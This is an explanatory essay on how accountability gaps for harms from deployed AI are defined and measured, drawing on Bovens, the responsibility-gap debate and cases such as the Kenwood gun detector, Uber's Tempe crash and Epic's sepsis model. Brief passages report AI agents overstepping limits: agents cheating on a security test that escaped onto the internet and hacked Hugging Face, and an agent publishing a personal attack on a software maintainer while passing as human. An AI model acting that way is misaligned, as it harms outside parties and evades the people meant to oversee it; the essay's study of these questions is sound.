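# Accountability gaps for harms from deployed AI systems and how they are measured

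## What accountability for an AI harm consists of

Accountability for a harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that those who built, bought or ran the system must explain their actions to people or organisations that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An accountability gap exists when any part of this arrangement is missing or does not work. AI systems are prone to such gaps because several organisations are usually involved in one system, and each has only part of the control and knowledge.

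On October 20, 2025, police went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after gun-detection software flagged a bag of crisps as a firearm. Four students allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. In November 2026 they sued Omnilert, the company behind the software, along with the county, school officials and police officers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the software scans footage from the school's existing cameras and Omnilert's staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it to school security. School officials then decide whether to involve the police. The officers detained the students after the original alert had been cancelled.

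Because the work is divided, the parties in this chain can each blame someone else, whether or not they do so in court. Omnilert can say that its product only flags objects and that the school decides whether to involve the police. The school can say that Omnilert's reviewers were there to catch false alarms, and the officers can say that they were responding to a report of a gun. The students' complaint targets the handoffs between these parties. It accuses school officials of bringing in the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*.

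### Bovens's definition

Much of the literature on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a test of whether a European agency was accountable at all, and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His narrow definition describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

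Much of what is called accountability lacks some of these parts. A company that posts its test results online is being transparent, but no particular forum has to scrutinise them. A school that consults parents before buying a system is inviting participation, but the consultation comes before the conduct the school would have to justify.

Scholars disagree about whether the seventh part, the possibility of consequences, is necessary, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because it distinguishes an account from information that an actor provides voluntarily. He avoids the word "sanctions", though. Many ombudsmen obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and an audit office may expose waste that only parliament can act on. A forum that has never fined anyone may therefore be working well, so a low number of penalties does not by itself prove an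 accountability gap.

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum: political (elected representatives, voters), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors), professional (peers and disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups, clients, the public). He doubts that social forums always provide full accountability, because they often have no power to judge or sanction. The Kenwood students were in that position until they sued, since they could ask the school for an explanation but needed a court to compel one.

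Bovens's later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. Measuring an accountability gap means examining the mechanism rather than a vendor's pledge to be accountable, which belongs to the first concept.

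### Wieringa's application to algorithms

Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, sorted 242 articles, 93 of them core, by the parts of Bovens's definition. Wieringa mainly adds the element of time to that definition. An algorithmic system changes as people plan, build and update it, so no single actor could account for all of it at any one moment. Wieringa therefore proposes a "networked account", which several actors give to several forums over the life of the system, and maps accountability questions onto six stages of software development.

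Planning and analysis come before the fact (*ex ante*). The actor should be able to say why anyone needs the system, which alternatives it rejected, whose values went into the design, and whom the system will affect. For a gun detector, this includes saying who decided how many false alarms were acceptable.

During design, implementation and testing (*in medias res*), accountability questions cover how the system works, how its makers tested it, what they changed as a result, and how much discretion and information the user gets. For example, a security guard can do more with an alert that includes an enlarged image than with one that contains only the word "gun".

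Once the system is in use and under maintenance (*ex post*), someone has to check whether it still matches its specification and what the organisation can tell a person about how a decision was made. Consequences also belong to this stage. Wieringa acknowledges that the boundaries between stages are not strict, since a failed test can send a team back to planning.

In an accountability relation, the actor informs the forum, the forum discusses the account, and consequences may follow. An evaluator can rate each of these three steps separately. An actor may supply extensive documentation that nobody questions, or face intense questioning that leads to no consequences. In Wieringa's scheme, an actor can fail by giving the forum too much information as well as too little.

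The scheme draws on articles from 2008 to 2018, and its *ex ante* questions suit an organisation that commissions software for a known purpose. They suit the developer of a general-purpose model less well. Others adapt the model to many uses, so the developer cannot say in advance whom every use will affect, and someone who adapts or deploys it has to answer that question.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

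Writers on computing often treat responsibility as legal liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticises this habit because it leaves out answerability. Four ideas need separating, and the easiest way is to find cases where each is present without the others.

*Causing a harm.* Without the crisps there would have been no alert, so the student's snack was a cause of the police stop. But nobody would blame the student, sue over the snack or demand a justification for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson makes the general point in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that showing a harm would not have happened without someone's act only shows that the act was one of many causal conditions.

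Suppose two engineers each approve a detector they know is unsafe, and either approval would have been enough to release it. Neither approval passes the "but for" test, because the detector would have been released without it. Both engineers are still *morally responsible*, even if no law makes them pay and nobody ever asks them about it. Thompson argues that if "someone else would have done it" were a valid excuse, everyone involved could use it and no one would be responsible.

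*Legal liability* is a duty to compensate, and it can fall on a party that had no part in the harm. A company that buys a smaller firm may take on that firm's old lawsuits. If it settles them before anyone testifies, it pays for a harm that it neither caused nor was at fault for, without giving any explanation.

Someone can be accountable for a harm without having caused it, being to blame for it or owing damages. For example, a minister answers to parliament for a blunder by officials the minister never met, and may have to resign. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability.

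The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing on computing in the 1990s, tied accountability more closely to blame. She called people accountable when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are blameworthy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, reconciles this view with the one that separates accountability from blame. It argues that blame is almost always enough to require someone to answer for a harm, but that a person's place in the hierarchy, ability to explain or wealth can be enough too. This seems right, and it has a practical benefit, because a forum can demand an account before philosophers settle their dispute over whether AI can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person is fairly to blame.

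### Who controls and knows what

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites a list of seven lifecycle stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and training, model verification, deployment, operation and monitoring, and the system's use and effects. The table groups these stages and gives each actor's usual position, which contracts can change.

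| Actor | Planning, data, training | Verification, deployment | Operation, monitoring, use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure provider (computing power, hosting) | Controls access to computing; knows how much a customer uses, rarely why | Sets hosting terms; knows the customer | Can cut off service; holds some logs, rarely sees the harm |
| General-purpose developer | Chooses data and training; knows the model best | Chooses tests and terms of release; cannot foresee every use | Can change a model it hosts; relies on others to report effects |
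| Application developer | Chooses the task and any base model; may know little of that model's training | Sets thresholds and interface; knows its own test results | Ships fixes; knows what customers report |
| Deployer | Decides whether to buy and for what; knows the setting | Decides where the system runs and under what rules; knows what the vendor discloses | Can suspend the system; receives complaints |
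| User (the person operating it) | Seldom has a say; knows the daily work | Has whatever training the deployer gives | Accepts or rejects an output; sees the case at hand, seldom the reasons for the output |
| Affected people | Seldom have a say; may not know of the plan | May not know that the system is running | Can complain or sue; know the harm, often not its source |
| Regulator | Sets rules; knows what firms must file | Can demand tests where the law allows | Can investigate and penalise; knows what reports and complaints reveal |

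At Kenwood, Omnilert was the application developer and, through its reviewers, also helped operate the system. The school district was the deployer, security staff and police were users, and the students were affected people who had never used the system. Roles can also change. NTIA points out that a deployer becomes a developer when it fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data).

Some commenters told NTIA that developers should be accountable because they know most about the model, while others said deployers should be because context determines the actual effects. NTIA concluded that both should be, with developers informing deployers about intended uses and deployers reporting actual effects back to developers. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* similarly ties each actor's accountability to its role, its context and its ability to act. But shared accountability leaves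 unclear whom a harmed person should contact first, and legal duties, where they exist, may divide responsibility differently.

For measuring accountability gaps, it is useful to count a system as deployed if its outputs can affect people or property outside the team testing it. This includes paid products, free chatbots, pilots on real people, tools that an employer uses on its own staff, models inside other products, and downloaded models that someone runs privately. It also includes later updates, and decisions that still stand after the organisation has switched the system off. A laboratory test with no outside effects doesn't count, but a test that affects an outside party does, whatever the developer calls it. For example, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet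 and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform.

### Many hands and Nissenbaum's other barriers

Finding an answerable person in a large organisation was already difficult before AI. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. It is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Thompson asked what each person contributed and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the usual responses, which were to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody.

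Individuals can be held responsible for more than one might expect. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, and anyone who buys a gun detector should expect false alarms. But Thompson later conceded that after an oil spill or a bank failure, the sum of every individual's fault still looks small beside the damage. The proposed remedy is to name independent, well-informed overseers in advance and make them responsible for finding and fixing defects in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. It is hard for overseers to be both independent and well informed, because people learn most about an organisation by getting close to it.

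In 1996, Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and identified three other barriers to accountability. In Cooper and colleagues' account of her argument, the problem arises at four levels in software. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. Machine learning adds ready-made models, each already the work of many people. AI agents may extend the problem further. A Harvard lecturer told Farrar that one agent can split a task among thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

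The second barrier is the "bug", the idea that errors are a natural hazard of software for which nobody is accountable. This excuse is stronger now than in 1996, because statistical systems make some errors that no amount of care can remove. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with 94% accuracy. Its developers can call each missed tumour an expected error and any drop in accuracy after release a bug.

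Some of this is fair, but even when the error rate is known, people made many choices that need explaining. Baltimore County connected its detector to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera raised one false alert in ten years, the district would still get about two a day (7,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 1.9). People chose the detector's threshold and decided, or failed to decide, what armed officers should do with an alert.

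The third barrier to accountability is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is a cause but has no intentions. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but people there had chosen to release the chatbot to the public.

The fourth barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does in their terms of service, and some cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now also blame users, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. They propose strict liability, a duty to pay without proof of fault, for the party best placed to prevent the harm. This would move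 the cost off the victim, but it would not ensure that the company explains what happened.

Cooper and colleagues do not consider any of the barriers permanent. They point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as one more bug, but instead came to expect developers to correct them. They also describe tracing a harm through ready-made models as a technical problem that can be addressed. How far anyone solves it in practice has to be checked case by case.

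### An order of work

This suggests that a researcher measuring an accountability gap could start by naming the harm and the part of Bovens's relation that seems to be missing. A missing forum and a missing payment require different evidence. The researcher could then trace one case through the actors to see who could have acted and who knew enough to. The next step would be to check what duties each actor had, in law or by contract, and then what each did in practice, since a rule that someone must review every alert shows little about how well anyone reviews it. The last step would be to check whether the harmed person got an explanation, a correction or money, and whether anybody changed the system.

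## Deciding what counts as a gap

Evaluators must first decide what counts as an accountability gap, and that decision largely determines what they find. One evaluator could record the Kenwood stop as a gap because nobody could have predicted that particular false alert. Another could find no gap because the school district chose to buy the detector and can answer for that choice. A third could ignore blame and record a gap because the students needed a court to compel an explanation.

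Philosophers have argued over the first two positions for more than twenty years. Their debate, about the "responsibility gap", concerns only moral responsibility. It still matters for measurement, because an organisation that excuses a harm by saying "nobody could have foreseen this" is relying on one side of the debate.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.

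The second premise is that somebody usually has this control over an ordinary machine. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down the house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

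The third premise is that learning machines disrupt this handover. They change their own rules while running, so no manual can specify what they will do. Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. They can read and correct an expert system's written rules, but they have to run tests to infer what a neural network has learned, because that is spread across many numerical weights. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, often while already in service, so some mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the elevator had adjusted itself to the building's traffic.

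The fourth premise is that human supervisors often cannot make up for the loss of control. The machine may have more information than they do or work too fast for them, or it may be in use because no expert is available. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do. He also argues that the gap will widen because society will not give them up.

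The third premise conflates predicting a particular error with knowing that errors of that kind will happen. In one of Matthias's own examples, the designers of a lung cancer detector make missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the system's limits are known beforehand. But the designers chose that trade-off, and they could explain it to a healthy patient diagnosed with cancer. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics about a machine can't guarantee that its next result will be correct. That is true, but surgeons can't guarantee results either, and they are still accountable for their operations.

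In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". Much of the sceptics' case rests on that point. Matthias's argument also fits some current systems only loosely. A language model whose weights stay fixed between releases does not learn during use in his sense, although its makers cannot predict all its answers.

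### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but in the aircraft's case Sparrow rejects each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they never encouraged. The commanding officer accepts some risk of stray hits, as with artillery, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

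Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to bear responsibility. He then argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using a weapon is unethical if nobody can be. Sparrow concedes that every war has some accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically produce such deaths. Evidence for his argument would therefore need to show a pattern across many uses. Sparrow also thought the weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible.

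Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that after a harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers will often have been neither malicious nor reckless. Danaher calls the resulting mismatch, between the desire to punish and the lack of a proper target, the "retribution gap".

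Danaher distinguishes the retribution gap from a compensation gap, in which a victim cannot get paid. Lawmakers can close a compensation gap with strict liability or an insurance fund, but money does not satisfy the wish to see a guilty person punished. An evaluator who counted only payouts would therefore miss the retribution gap when victims are paid but nobody deserves punishment.

A believer in retribution could object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet wish to punish is still harmful, because it could lead people to scapegoat someone or lose trust in the law. One proposed remedy is to announce in advance that senior managers will answer for their company's robots, as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher worries that this could punish the wrong people. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his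 soldiers' crimes even though, by some accounts, communications had broken down and he did not know about them.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that these writers focused on blame and missed other problems. They distinguish four gaps and think a gap can arise even when the machine does not learn.

A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. One example is a crash involving an automated car. A driver, a carmaker, two software firms and data from other drivers all contribute to how the car behaves, and no individual could have predicted or prevented the crash.

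A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis, even if it is correct.

A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Some US states hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

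An *active responsibility gap* exists when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on users' privacy are somebody else's concern. They also mention soldiers who know the law of war but have had too little training on a new weapon to use it lawfully.

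The public accountability gap is the closest of the four to a failure of Bovens's relation between actor and forum. Evaluators can check for it directly by asking the public body for reasons and recording the response. The doctor's difficulty becomes an accountability gap in this sense if the patient suffers harm and no hospital board or court can obtain the reasons either. An active responsibility gap can exist before anything has gone wrong, so it is better to record it as a warning sign than to count it as a harm.

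### An error nobody could have foreseen

The sceptics are easiest to compare on a hard case. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person only presses the start button. One day the robots detect that a part is missing and make a substitute from other parts instead of stopping, so the finished car differs from the blueprint. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person at the button responsible for the whole outcome, but also denies that the robots decided anything. Suppose the substitute part later fails and injures a driver.

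In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over what an autonomous weapon does, because they can decide whether to deploy it. The factory's owner could likewise have left the robots switched off. This reply is convincing if the owner knew that the robots improvised when parts ran out, even though nobody could have predicted the particular substitute. But if nobody had reason to suspect that they would improvise, the owner controlled the switch without the knowledge that fair blame requires. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow by looking to the military chain of command, which spreads responsibility over more people but does not give any of them foresight.

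Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would not find a gap in either version. They argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real issue is whether the builders kept the risk at a morally acceptable level. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this begs the question by assuming that someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their objection is weaker in any industry that agrees on such a standard.

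Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap and treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machines. In the factory case, people could still demand an explanation from the carmaker and insist that it change the robots. This seems right, but it does not show that anyone was to blame.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why a gap would matter if one existed. If the injured driver gets treatment and compensation, it is not obvious what else is missing. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, but Königs could avoid that objection by choosing another word. A better objection comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who argue that people who can regularly excuse themselves have less reason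 to be careful. This objection is much stronger for a class of harms in which the excuse has become routine than for a single unforeseeable accident, which more care would not have prevented. Danaher later went further than Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it.

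Only the philosopher Trystan Goetze holds that the injured driver can turn to somebody even when nobody was at fault. *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that the people who create a system can be vicariously responsible for what it does, much as parents are responsible for a window their young child breaks. Sparrow uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, since nobody holds parents responsible for children who have left their care. So it matters whether a system has left its makers' care. A model that a developer hosts, updates and can switch off is still in the developer's care, while one that strangers have downloaded and altered is closer to having left it. Goetze's view does not settle which of a system's many creators should be held responsible first, or how much they owe.

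The sceptics have the stronger argument in most realistic cases, because developers and deployers usually know what kinds of error to expect. A forum can demand an account without first settling who is to blame, so evaluators can leave the philosophical question open and check claims that a harm was unforeseeable against test results, complaints and earlier incidents. The factory, for example, could no longer claim that improvised parts were unforeseeable after the first report of one.

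### When the nearest person takes the blame

A case can look resolved when the wrong person has taken the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

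One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Those mistakes were real, but a person can be at fault and still get far more than a fair share of the blame, which makes this kind of gap hard to measure.

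To distinguish a crumple zone from a fair finding of fault, an evaluator needs to know what the blamed person could have done. Suppose a guard has ten seconds to judge each alert from a blurred image and cannot cancel a call to the police. Disciplining the guard for a false alarm would suggest a crumple zone, especially if no one questioned the managers who set those conditions. If the guard had a clear image and five minutes but never looked, the discipline might be deserved. Counting the cases in which "someone was held accountable" would not distinguish between the two.

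### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call an arrangement of people, systems and institutions "constitutively unaccountable" if it contains no actor able to explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. They argue that effort within such an arrangement cannot produce accountability, so the arrangement itself has to change. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a position that exists only because rules create it and that nobody can gain through expertise alone.

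Nguyen and colleagues drew their framework from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned it into 20 diagnostic questions. One is whether a bad outcome can be traced to a specific decision, data source or person. They tried the questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions their questions cover.

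The number means less than it appears to. Two of the questions ask whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Nguyen and colleagues say no AI system does, so even a spam filter would score two on these questions, regardless of who runs it. A worse arrangement can also get a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues did not detect automation bias in OpenClaw, but only because the design left no human in the loop to be biased. They report no test of whether two assessors would give the same answers, and they applied the questions to a single case, which they chose partly because the agent was so autonomous.

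The matplotlib case also seems a weak example of impossibility. Somebody was running the agent, but outsiders could not find out who. A registration rule might have fixed that. Nguyen and colleagues do place their conditions on a scale, and think that new rules or incentives would overcome most of them. Holding the AI system itself to account remains impossible, but people can avoid that problem by holding a human or a company accountable instead.

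A better candidate for a gap is the ownerless agent described in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). It earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's funds. This might pay the victim, but it would not produce anyone who could explain why the owner set up the agent to run unattended.

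### Five gaps that an evaluator can observe

The arguments above point to five kinds of accountability gap that leave observable traces. There may be no eligible party, too many parties, the wrong party, no evidence or no consequence. The first is closest to what Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, and is probably the rarest, since most deployed systems have a living owner or an existing company behind them. It is important to distinguish it from missing evidence, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly splits the philosophers' concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

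In an invented sample of 50 harms, there is no eligible party in 2 cases, no evidence in 15, and no consequence in 20, including 8 that also lack evidence. An evaluator who counts only cases with no eligible party reports a gap in 4% of them, while one who counts all three kinds reports 58% (2 + 15 + 20 − 8 = 29 of 50). Both figures are correct, so a published rate means little without the definition behind it. Because one harm can show several kinds of gap, it is safer to record each kind separately before calculating a total.

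| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Observation that would show it | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eligible party | Nobody exists who could answer | A full list of those who built, supplied, ran or owned the system contains no living person or existing organisation that any forum could call on to answer for the harm | A responsible party exists but is hiding, which is a gap in evidence |
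| Too many parties | Several could answer, and each points to another | Letters or court filings in which every party names a different one, and no forum has divided responsibility among them | The law already lets the harmed person claim the full amount from any of them |
| Wrong party | Blame or cost falls on someone with little control | Logs and work rules show that the blamed person lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the harm, while a party that had them faced nothing | The blamed person neglected a task that was realistic to carry out |
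| No evidence | A forum cannot establish who did what | A dated request for logs, test results or an operator's identity ends in refusal or silence, or shows that nobody kept the records | The evaluator lacks access, but a court or regulator has it |
| No consequence | A forum finds that someone should put the harm right, and nothing follows | By a deadline fixed in advance, such as a year after the finding, there is no correction, apology, payment, penalty or change to the system | A confidential settlement, or an appeal that is still open |

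## Tracing one harm through the chain of actors

An investigator can see the five kinds of gap by tracing a single harm back through the people and organisations behind it in five steps.

1. Fix the harm. Write down who suffered what and when, and what would have happened if the system had worked. An inaccurate model harms nobody until its output, or its silence, changes what happens to a person.
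2. List the decisions that led to the harm, working backwards from the injury to the choice to build or buy the system. Include things that nobody decided, such as a test that nobody ran.
3. Put an actor beside each decision. Leave a blank if nobody knows who made it.
4. For each actor, record its control (what it could have changed), its knowledge (what it knew or could have found out at the time), its duty (what a law, contract or job required of it), the evidence that survives, and the forum that can make it explain.
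5. Mark the blanks and mismatches, such as a duty without the control needed to carry it out, and name the kind of gap each one shows.

Listing decisions before actors helps because an investigator who starts from an organisation chart tends to find only the tasks on it. At Kenwood, someone should have told the officers that the gun alert was no longer valid, but an investigator would not learn that from a list of job titles. Separate entries for "unknown" and "none" also help distinguish what the investigator still has to ask about from what the investigator has found to be absent.

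### Role, causal, moral and legal responsibility

People mean different things when they call someone "responsible", so each entry in the trace needs a label for the sense intended. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) propose writing each claim as "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and specifying which of four senses applies.

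*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Causal responsibility* means causing a harm, *moral responsibility* means being to blame for it, and *legal responsibility* includes liability for it, court orders and punishment. Role responsibility is the most useful of the four before anything has gone wrong, because an organisation can already check whether every safety task has an owner.

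To build a model, a team lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, then the tasks they perform and what they produce while the system is running. The team works back from these to the development tasks behind them, and connects everything with labelled arrows such as "uses" or "subordinate to". It then checks the tasks against a set of guidewords, a technique from industrial safety reviews, to see whether any is insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late or incorrect.

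Ryan and colleagues trace the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, through the chain of actors. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as different kinds of object and lost track of her path each time, so its warning came late. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

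Their table lists eight findings about the accident. It lists Uber's self-driving unit as a causal contributor in four of them: limited monitoring of the driver's attention, poor risk analysis, a deactivated automatic braking system and a weak safety culture. The liability entry for all four is "not tested". Prosecutors had said the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with the victim's family out of court. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and is the only actor in the table with any liability.

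That looks a lot like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, although the driver was at fault. A one-line summary such as "the driver pleaded guilty" would leave out the four contributions that no court examined.

Some of the labels are debatable. Ryan and colleagues label the poor risk analysis a causal contribution but do not assign moral responsibility for it, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. These conditions may excuse an individual engineer, but they are a weaker excuse for the company, which was the source of at least some of the pressure. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective. They also leave the pedestrian out of the diagram because she had no task in the system, and their notation has no symbol for a forum. Tracing accountability requires both the harmed person and the forum,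 so the sepsis table below includes them.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and fast treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis. The model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

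In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other reports involving the company.

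At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it set off alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert (6,971 ÷ 183).

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why the team's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, at the time they notice it. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician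 had acted.

Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Both figures could therefore be accurate, and an investigator filling in the "knowledge" column would want to know whether hospitals understood which definition the figure in Epic's documents used. The difference was large in practice. In later work described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations at other hospitals.

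### The developer's reply

Epic said the Michigan analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It called Michigan's threshold relatively low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and said a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses better. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could read about its accuracy on Epic's website for users. In Becker's Hospital Review, Epic repeated the point about tuning (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) and said that each organisation chooses its own threshold (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*).

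The threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold was also within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. Retraining the model on Michigan's own patients might have helped, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as having static coefficients, meaning the weight it gave to each factor was fixed.

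Epic's reply is more useful as evidence about roles. If hospitals had to tune the model before relying on it, someone at each hospital had to do the tuning, and someone had to check that it had worked. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. In Ryan and colleagues' terms, the local check was often a missing task. The developer could assume its customers would do it, and the customers could assume the developer's published accuracy made it unnecessary.

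### Filling in the table

The Michigan study counts missed cases, which aren't the same as harms. Doctors recognised and treated many of those patients without help from the model. To show a harm, an investigator would need to find a patient whose treatment was late and would have come sooner if the alert had worked.

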